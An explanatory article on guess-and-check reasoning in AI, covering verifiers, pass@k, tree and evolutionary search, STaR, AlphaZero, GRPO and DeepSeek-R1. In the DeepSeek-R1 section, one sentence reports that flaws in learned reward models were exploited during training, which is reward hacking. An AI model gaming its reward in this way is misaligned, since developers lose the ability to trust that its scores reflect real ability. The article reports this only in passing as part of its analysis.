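# Can Guessing and Search Lead to Reliable Reasoning? The Roles of Checkers, Grounding and Human Feedback

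## The loop of guessing, checking and learning

Guessing and checking, which computer scientists call "generate and test", is a way of solving problems in which one process proposes solutions and another accepts or rejects them. AI developers use it to pick a good answer out of many and to train a system on the answers that passed. The guesses can come from a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and the checks can come from a calculator, a program that checks proofs, an experiment or a person.

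Suppose a program has to find a factor of 8,633 other than 1 and 8,633 itself. If such factors exist, at least one is no larger than 92, because two factors above 92 would multiply to more than 8,633. The program therefore guesses whole numbers at random from 2 to 92. Only one of these 91 candidates, 89, works (89 × 97 = 8,633), so a single guess is right about 1.1% of the time. The program checks each guess by division, which is quick and exact, and discards any that leaves a remainder. After 500 guesses, the chance that it has found 89 is 1 − (90/91)^500, or about 99.6%. The program never reports a wrong factor, but in the other 0.4% of runs it reports nothing.

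A system with a very poor guesser can be reliable, but it needs many tries, sometimes too many to be practical. For a 600-digit number of the kind that protects encrypted messages, checking a guess by division is still fast. Any answer the program gave would be correct, but random guessing would almost certainly not find a factor in the lifetime of the universe.

### The parts of the loop

The generator proposes candidates, here by random draw. The verifier, or checker, accepts or rejects them, here by division. A selection rule then picks the output, here the first candidate that passes. If the verifier gives scores instead of a yes or no, the rule may pick the candidate with the highest score. Some systems have no verifier and pick the most common answer.

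The factoring program does not learn, so its five-hundredth guess is as poor as its first. It could learn by practising on thousands of odd numbers if, after each success, the kind of number that worked became a little likelier to be guessed. Even numbers never divide odd ones, so the program would gradually stop guessing them. For 8,633, that would leave 45 candidates instead of 91 and double the hit rate to 2.2%, although nobody had told the program anything about odd and even numbers. However, its learned preferences would fit the problems it practised on. Given twice a large prime, it would never guess 2, the only number in its range that works.

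A verifier can err by accepting a wrong candidate (a false positive) or by rejecting a right one (a false negative). A sound verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, though it may reject right ones. The factoring program needs only a sound verifier to guarantee that any answer it returns is correct. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the program has to make more guesses.

Verifiers also differ in how much a generator can learn from a failed guess. Cziko's (1995) book chapter *Universal Selection Theory* describes a thief with a stolen bank card and 10,000 possible four-digit codes. Each failure rules out one code and gives no hint about the rest. A check that returns only "right" or "wrong" on a mathematical answer is similar, so a generator that never finds the answer learns almost nothing from it. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser learns more from each trial,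 because the yield rises and falls smoothly and each result helps show what to try next. But graded feedback can also lead to a poor choice. If a low dose of a drug helps a little, a middling dose hardly at all and a high dose most, someone who improves the dose by small steps will settle on the low one.

### Language models as guessers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A program produces an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The draws usually differ from one run to the next, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer, so a single model can produce many candidate answers to the same question.

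A base model is what comes out of training on text alone, before any reinforcement learning. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain, developers start from random parameters and adjust them on very large collections of text, often trillions of tokens, so as to raise the sum

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where uᵢ is the token that actually comes next, the tokens after the bar are the k before it, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in this sum refers to truth, and a false sentence that people often write does well by it. During this training the model sees the correct token after each prediction, whatever it predicted. In use it continues from its own output, so an early slip becomes part of the text from which everything later follows.

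Many models write a chain of thought before the final answer. This is intermediate text, such as the sub-totals in an arithmetic problem. Two samples can reach the same answer through quite different chains.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more probable. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) identifies how a system should learn from consequences as one of the questions that have stayed central while the field's algorithms changed. For a language model, the action is the text it writes, and what it learns depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

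In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a verifier that returns +1 or −1, and an algorithm, group relative policy optimization, that samples several answers to one question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. Together these cover the loop's guessing, checking and learning. As examples of what a check can confirm, they give a correct mathematical solution and code that compiles. The second check is weaker, because code can compile and still compute the wrong thing.

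Researchers score a generator by pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves on a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts at a problem succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as in the 8,633 example.

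Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10. For example, a model that solves each of 100 problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does a model that always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 70. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's score rises to about 97%, while the second's stays at 30%. A verifier would help the first model a great deal but not the second.

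Pass@k still needs careful interpretation, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, even if nothing in the system could identify that attempt. A user gets the full benefit only with a verifier that makes no mistakes. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. For example, answers in the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, one of the common benchmarks listed by van Duijn and colleagues, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random-number generator with 1,000 attempts at each problem would score a pass@1000 of about 63%.

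### Generate and test before language models

The method is about as old as artificial intelligence. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described a program, the Logic Theorist, that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Two years later, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported its results on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each, by searching selectively with rules of thumb about what to try. Exhaustive search, the main alternative that Newell, Shaw and Simon could devise, would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

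The program also kept the theorems it had proved and used them in later proofs. Its makers tested how much this mattered. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in one step, in about ten seconds. With the axioms and only one earlier theorem, 2.03, it took three steps and fifteen minutes. With the axioms alone, it failed. This was learning of a kind, although the program only gained theorems and its rules for guessing did not change. Reusing the theorems was safe because each one had been proved; a false theorem could have made any later proof that relied on it unsound.

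In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a general theory of knowledge based on guessing and checking, which he called "blind variation and selective retention". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell held that every gain in knowledge comes from this process, including the shortcuts that appear to replace it. Vision, for example, lets an animal avoid obstacles without bumping into them, but it evolved by trial and error, and in Campbell's view it still works by trial and error. He cautioned that these shortcuts are more efficient than the processes they stand in for but not necessarily more accurate, a caution that applies equally to artificial checkers.

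Cziko quotes many of Campbell's forerunners in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, another chapter of the same book. The economist W. Stanley Jevons thought that even in great discoverers "the erroneous guesses must be many times as numerous" as the sound ones. Paul Souriau wrote in 1881 that an inventor knows how the series of thoughts must end but not how it should begin, which fairly describes someone with a test but no method. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind combined ideas blindly, and that a sense of harmony, which is also a fallible verifier, let only a few through. Cziko concedes that none of these writers had strong arguments or evidence for their view.

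Much of the later dispute came from the word "blind". After decades of defending the theory, Simonton (2022) admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he wrongly equated blind variations with random ones. Campbell never required randomness. A thief who tries the codes 0000, 0001 and 0002 in order isn't guessing at random, but he is still blind because he doesn't know beforehand which code will work. Simonton now defines sightedness, the opposite of blindness, as s = puv, where p is the initial probability that a person produces the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far the person knew its usefulness in advance. All three range from 0 to 1, so sightedness is a matter of degree. Simonton made the scale for human creators, but a language model's guesses clearly belong somewhere in the middle of it too, because training on text has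 made them much better than chance but not good enough to trust without checking.

Other critics reject the scheme itself. Gabora (2013) uses Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to argue that each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches never compete under one standard. This seems right about painting, but it does much less damage to the scheme in factoring or logic, where the test stays the same. Cziko largely agrees with Campbell, but thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that fits one thing to another must work by selection. A locksmith can make a key without guessing by putting a blank into the lock and filing it along the marks the lock leaves. Cziko says the same of neural networks trained by backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its error.

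That exception matters here because language models are neural networks that learn from text in this way. The modern loop therefore combines direct instruction by text, which makes the generator, with selection, which comes afterwards. Learning from text gave the old method a source of plausible guesses on almost any subject, which the Logic Theorist lacked. Two well-known examples of the learning step are AlphaZero (2017), which learned board games by playing against itself, and STaR (2022), which trained a language model on its own explanations when they ended in right answers. RLVR has since made this step a regular part of training.

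### A correct answer and a valid argument

The Logic Theorist had to meet a stricter standard than most systems that came after it. Newell and colleagues define a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or an earlier theorem, or follows from previous statements by the rules of logic. One of those rules lets the prover replace a variable with another expression, provided it does so everywhere the variable appears. For example, replacing p with (p or q) in "(p or p) implies p" gives "([p or q] or [p or q]) implies (p or q)". Replacing only the first p breaks the rule and gives "([p or q] or p) implies p", which is false whenever p is false and q is true. Checking the steps of the proof catches this error immediately.

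A check of the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, since it would also wrongly reduce 16/63 to 1/3. A verifier that compares only final answers would accept the work on 16/64, and a learning step would then make striking out digits more likely. The verifier would also reject a good method with one slip in the last line.

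A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. For example, "All primes are odd; 2 is a prime; therefore 2 is odd" is valid, but its first premise is false. Reliable reasoning needs both valid steps and true premises, and a final answer that matches the expected one is only indirect evidence of either.

### Three questions about reliability

The question of whether guessing and checking leads to reliable reasoning can mean three things. The first is whether the answers released by the whole system are correct. For factoring they are, even when the generator fails about 99 times in 100. A sound verifier rejects wrong answers, and a generator with enough coverage produces a correct answer for it to accept.

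Or they may be asking whether the generator itself becomes reliable. A system can be very reliable with a verifier even if its generator is very unreliable alone. Without division to check its guesses, the factoring program trained on odd numbers will guess a factor of 8,633 incorrectly 44 times in 45. Pass@1 measures the generator's reliability, which matters in practice because someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually reads one answer that no verifier has checked.

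The hardest case is problems that nobody can check, such as a forecast for the next ten years or a long argument about what a law ought to say. A pass@1 figure can't directly measure performance on these problems, because computing one requires a way to tell right answers from wrong. The evidence has to come from checkable problems unlike those in training, or from grounding, which is a link to something that determines correctness independently of the system's own judgment, such as the result of an experiment. Performance on familiar problems is weak evidence. The factoring program doubled its hit rate on odd numbers, but nobody could have told from that record alone that it would never factor twice a large prime.

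## Searching with a checker that makes no mistakes

The formula from the factoring example, 1 − (1 − p)^k, holds for any generator whose verifier never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Each attempt is wrong with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that it is right. If the attempts are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all k attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The verifier finds a right answer whenever there is at least one, so the search succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

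A generator that is right 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 99.3% chance in 500. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 here. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts could help a fairly weak model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, was given a set of reported faults in real software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by the cheaper DeepSeek model also solved more than one attempt by GPT-4o (29.6% against 24%), and cost about $11 for the whole set instead of $39. The repairs were checked with the projects'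 own tests, which can pass a wrong repair, so some of the fixes counted in the 56% may be wrong.

### What spoils the arithmetic

By the formula, even thousands of attempts will probably all fail when p is very close to zero. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Brown and colleagues saw this problem when they tested Pythia, an older family of eight models, on a set of competitive programming problems. None of the eight solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. They suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

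An average p can also be misleading. Gemma-2B, another small model, had a pass@1 of 0.02% on the same programming problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 7.1% of them, but it would have solved about 86% if its chance of success had been the same on every problem.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where such gaps come from. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, because a few with a tiny p stayed unsolved long after the rest. Suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems in a test. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 attempts to bring that share down to 1% and another 100 to halve it. On a single problem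 with p at 50%, seven attempts bring the chance of failure below 1%.

Attempts may also resemble one another, since a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it the same way again. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a rule of thumb that they admit is crude: if the successes have a correlation of ρ, k attempts are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 100 attempts are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten. This correlation partly reflects the uneven difficulty of the questions. Separate draws from one model on one question are independent, so a habitual misreading appears as a low p on that question, and as correlation only when we pool many questions.

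The strongest models of 2026 have the same trouble. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code by themselves. Each agent received chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests judged the result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finishing 66.7% of chains in a single attempt and 83.9% within eight attempts. If every chain had had the same 66.7% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would have finished more than 99.9% of them. The agents mostly failed on the same chains. All ten failed the same 16% of chains on the first try, and all ten finished another 16%.

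Even where the formula holds exactly, the attempts cost money. If each attempt costs $1, solving a problem costs $100 on average when p is 1% and $100,000 when p is 0.001%, even if checking is free.

### Checking every step

A long solution has a low p because the generator has many chances to go wrong. If a problem needs ten steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A system that checks only finished attempts therefore needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps.

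If the verifier checks each step as soon as the generator writes it, the system can keep the right steps and redraw only the wrong ones. Each step then takes two tries on average, so a 10-step solution takes an average of 20 step attempts. In general, with n steps that are each right with probability q, checking each step reduces the average from (1/q)^n attempts at the whole solution to n/q attempts at single steps. For 20 steps at even odds, that is a drop from about a million whole attempts to 40 step attempts.

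Checking each step saves much less when the steps are already reliable. With 20 steps that are each right 95% of the time, checking only at the end takes about 2.8 full attempts, or 56 steps, while checking each step takes about 21. Cuadron and Gupta's agents come close to this case. They completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, and they got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking a test, which is close to 0.95^20, or about 36%.

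In the same experiments, though, an outside check after each request helped less than the calculation above suggests. An agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of chains that ended in working order from 51% to 59%. The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but these agents often could not tell what was wrong. With two of the models, Cuadron and Gupta repeated the rejection for up to eight rounds, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without details.

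A valid step may not bring a search any closer to its goal. Someone solving 3x + 5 = 20 can keep adding 7 to both sides forever without breaking a rule of algebra. Suppose that at each of ten points the checker accepts two steps, of which only one leads to the goal. A system that chooses between them at random reaches the goal on average once in 1,024 runs, the same rate as without the checker. A long search therefore also needs a guide that estimates which valid steps are worth pursuing.

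### Tree search

Tree search gets this guidance from the results of its own earlier attempts. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) combined tree search with a language model to write programs in Dafny and Coq, two languages in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A checker can often judge an unfinished program, so the system can discard a bad beginning without completing it.

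The search keeps a tree of partial programs. The root is the task description, and each branch adds a few more lines. One round goes as follows.

1. The system starts at the root and moves down the tree, always taking the branch with the highest score, until it reaches a partial program to extend.
2. The language model adds lines until the checker can give a verdict.
3. If the new text fails, the system discards it and records −1. Nothing written later could rescue it, so this loses nothing. If the text passes but the program is incomplete, the system adds it to the tree and records +1. If the program is complete and passes, the search is over.
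4. The system passes the −1 or +1 back up to every earlier point on the path, which changes the scores for the next round.

The score of a branch is

w · c · √(log N / n) + (average of the values recorded so far),

where N is the number of visits to the point above, n is the number of visits to this branch, c sets how adventurous the search is, and w is a weight, equal to 1 for ordinary branches. The average favours branches that have done well. The square root favours branches that the search has hardly tried. Suppose that c and w are both 1 and the search has visited a point 16 times. A branch with 12 visits and an average of 0.5 scores about 0.98, and a branch with 3 visits and an average of 0.33 scores about 1.29, so the next round takes the less explored branch in spite of its poorer record. Every point also has a special branch with a lower weight. Choosing it makes the model write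 a fresh alternative at that point, so the search can't get stuck with a handful of bad early ideas.

The +1 for an incomplete program is deliberately optimistic, because it is the highest value a program can have and the checker has only found no error so far. If the program is a dead end, later extensions fail, their −1s lower its estimated value, and the search gradually shifts to other programs. The method thus abandons steps that are valid but useless, though only after wasting some tries on each dead end.

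Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method on 15 problems of their own. One asks for a search tree, an insert operation, and a proof that inserting an item keeps the tree in order. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than when the same model generated whole programs until one passed. In Coq, generating whole programs never worked within that limit. A conventional tree search, which had the model finish each program before checking it, did better than generating whole programs but worse than the method with early checks. This suggests that the early checks helped beyond what the tree search did by itself. However, the set of problems is small, and the model was modest even for 2024.

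### Evolutionary search

For many problems, we can score a finished solution exactly but have no useful way to check a partial one. One example is the search for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges). A computer can quickly check whether a collection is a cap set and count its points, but finding a large one is hard.

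FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, used evolutionary search on this problem. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) paired a language model with an automatic evaluator and beat the best known results on several problems. The model wrote short programs that construct a cap set, rather than listing its points directly. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes how a small validation program checked whether each set was valid and how large it was, and the model then combined features of the best programs into new ones.

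AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's later system, works in much the same way on code in any programming language. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system then puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program. Only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the database for use in the next round.

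Following a rising score can lead this search to a dead end, as it did for the person who raised the drug dose in small steps. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a variety of programs. It can divide them into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even when some of these score lower than the best program overall.

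In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that are themselves search procedures. Running the language model takes a lot of compute, but it only has to write a search procedure once, and an ordinary computer can then use that procedure to try many candidates.

The method evidently also works outside DeepMind. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new bounds on how many ones fit in a grid of zeros and ones before some forbidden block of ones has to appear. It used an AlphaEvolve-style search built on OpenEvolve, an open-source program. A grid that avoids the block proves only that at least that many ones will fit, so an exact answer also needs a proof that no grid can hold more. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, at a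 total cost of $28. It used a single script that makes one model call per round and has no database of programs, so the method evidently sometimes works without much of the evolutionary machinery. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Even when a checker can perfectly verify whether a solution is valid, people still have to decide what should count as progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring best guided the system towards valid solutions.

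### Searching for curves and for proofs

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what a very large search can and can't settle. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions, such as (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. From a few starting points, a standard rule for combining points produces others, often infinitely many. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the rational points.

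In 2024 the record was a curve of rank at least 29. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column (November 2026) describes how searches that relied heavily on AI raised the record to at least 30 and then 31 in August 2026, and later to at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves. Three of them are known to have rank at least 32. All the new records use a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular kind of surface into unusually promising curves. Li has since found several more surfaces that work.

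Anyone can check the claim "at least 32" by using exact arithmetic to confirm that 32 given rational points lie on the curve, then calculating whether they are independent. This is practical even for the record curve, although its equation, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted online, contains a number with more than 100 digits. "Exactly 32" is harder to prove, because there might be another independent point that nobody has found. In this case it follows only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, both unproven, are true.

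No search through curves can settle whether ranks have an upper limit. A curve of rank 33 would be one more example, and a failed search would leave infinitely many curves unchecked. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, told Quanta that a genuinely new idea seems necessary. A checker could accept a proof that ranks are bounded, or that they are not, but the search would then have to go through proofs instead of curves.

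In September 2026, OpenAI searched for proofs and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, pushed the groups towards different approaches and passed useful findings between them. One group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, had a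 proof 88 hours after the start. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can break down under a smooth outside force. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

The agents shared their results and people steered them, so this was far from 10,000 independent draws. Lean confirmed the proof after the 88 hours were over, so during the search the agents and OpenAI's staff relied on their own judgment. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (September 2026) traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Where OpenAI got it is in dispute. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic,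 while OpenAI denies having seen that work. All of this affects how much credit the search deserves for finding the proof, but not whether the proof is correct, because a sound verifier checked it.

### Paying again for each problem

OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. A search that finds nothing can cost just as much. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion output tokens that the agents used on all the problems they attempted.

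The search for a solution to the next problem then starts from almost the same place. AlphaEvolve doesn't change its language model's parameters, so the model's guesses about a new task are no better than before, however many programs AlphaEvolve has improved. Some results do carry over. An evolved search procedure may suit similar problems, and a solved problem may help with a harder one, as in OpenAI's run and in the Logic Theorist's use of its old theorems. But a generator with p at 1% needs about 100,000 attempts to solve 1,000 problems, and it is as unreliable on the last problem as on the first. If p rose to 10%, it would need about 10,000. An obvious way to try to raise p is to train the generator on the successes from earlier searches.

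## How successful guesses train a better guesser

Developers can fine-tune a language model on its successes, which means continuing its ordinary training on the solutions that passed the check. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They needed a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten examples of worked reasoning.

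1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a chain of thought and an answer. It gets one attempt at each question.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the chain of thought if they match.
3. If they don't match, the program puts the right answer into the prompt as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps successful reasoning but deletes the hint, so the training text looks as if the model had worked from the question alone.
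4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Without the hint, a question that the model keeps failing never enters the training set, and progress stops once the model solves no new questions. On addition problems, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums right, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on answers without working. In a further run that added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

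On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the method raised GPT-J's score from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that was trained directly on the answers, scored 73%. On school mathematics problems, the score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference. They added usable reasoning for just 0.5% of the training problems, probably because knowing the final number does little to help the model find the calculations that lead to it.

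The loop needs some successes to start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start it even on addition. More random sampling did not work as a substitute for hints. When Zelikman and colleagues tried it to find more right answers, more of those answers came with wrong working, and training on that working made the model worse.

### Expert iteration

STaR compares the model's answers with a fixed answer key. A board game has no such key, but a search can find better moves than the guesser that guides it, and the guesser can then train on those moves. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without searching. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert analyses them, and the apprentice trains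 to imitate the expert's choices. The expert then uses the improved apprentice to decide which moves to examine first, and the cycle repeats.

The expert and apprentice were tested on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The expert was at first an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. After training on the expert's choices, the apprentice, a neural network, won 87 of 162 games against it by guessing each move without any search.

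Putting the network inside the search helped even more. The guided search beat the ordinary one in 97% of games. It ran about half as fast, so the ordinary search could do twice as many simulations in the same time. But with twice the simulations, the ordinary search won only 56% of games against its original version. In this case, better guesses improved play far more than doubling the search did.

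Progress in each round is limited by how much the search improves on the network's guesses and how faithfully the network can copy the search. If the search only confirms the guesses, the network learns nothing from it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes in the same terms, took the method much further. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters. For any position, the network produces a probability p(a) for each move a and a forecast v of the result, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

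Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search guided by p as well as by the search's own results so far. The share of the search that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π(a). When the game ends, the rules fix its result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The squared difference pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The sum over moves pulls the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

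Suppose the network gives 70% to capturing a pawn and 20% to a quiet move. The search finds that the capture loses a queen four moves later and ends up spending 85% of its effort on the quiet move. Training then raises the quiet move's probability from 20% towards 85%. In similar positions later, the search starts with the better move and can look further ahead.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match after training, it lost no games. It examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. The rules of chess determine the winner without error, but a win doesn't show that every move was good. AlphaZero learns about individual moves from its search, and the results of games correct the search's forecasts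 of who will win.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Language models usually learn from something simpler than a tree search. The model writes several complete answers to one question, and training compares them. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR roughly follows a standard rule from reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ wᵢ ∇ log P(oᵢ | q).

Here q is the question, oᵢ is the i-th answer including its chain of thought, and ∇ log P(oᵢ | q) is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The weight wᵢ sets how far to move. In STaR, wᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model learns only from its right answers.

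Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces these weights with "advantages". If the G answers in a group receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose that two of eight answers are right, and that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

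An update that followed these weights without limit could wreck the model, so GRPO restrains it. The full method maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If ε is 0.2, a right answer gets no further credit once ρᵢ reaches 1.2. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

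When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a solution gets the same advantage. A sound step in a failed solution therefore becomes less likely, and a mistake in a solution that happens to succeed becomes more likely. The method can still work because, over many samples, good steps should appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones.

*DeepSeekMath* also found that training on fresh correct answers from the current model worked better than training on a fixed set from the starting model, mostly late in the run, when the two models differed more. GRPO did better still. However, its advantage over training on fresh correct answers doesn't isolate the value of learning from mistakes, because GRPO's rewards in this test were scores from a reward model, while the other method treated all correct answers alike.

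*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the first widely studied large-scale case. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first showing it human reasoning. At each training step, the model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Simple rules supplied the reward by comparing mathematical answers with known ones, running code against tests and checking the layout. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had seen their flaws exploited during training.

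R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers, since the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several training stages for the released model, R1. The rise in pass@1 shows that the generator became much more reliable on such problems, but not whether it gained new abilities or only used old ones more often.

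### Problems at the edge of ability

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward is 0, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. (A tiny number added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and point out that the problems a model could learn most from are the most likely to produce them.

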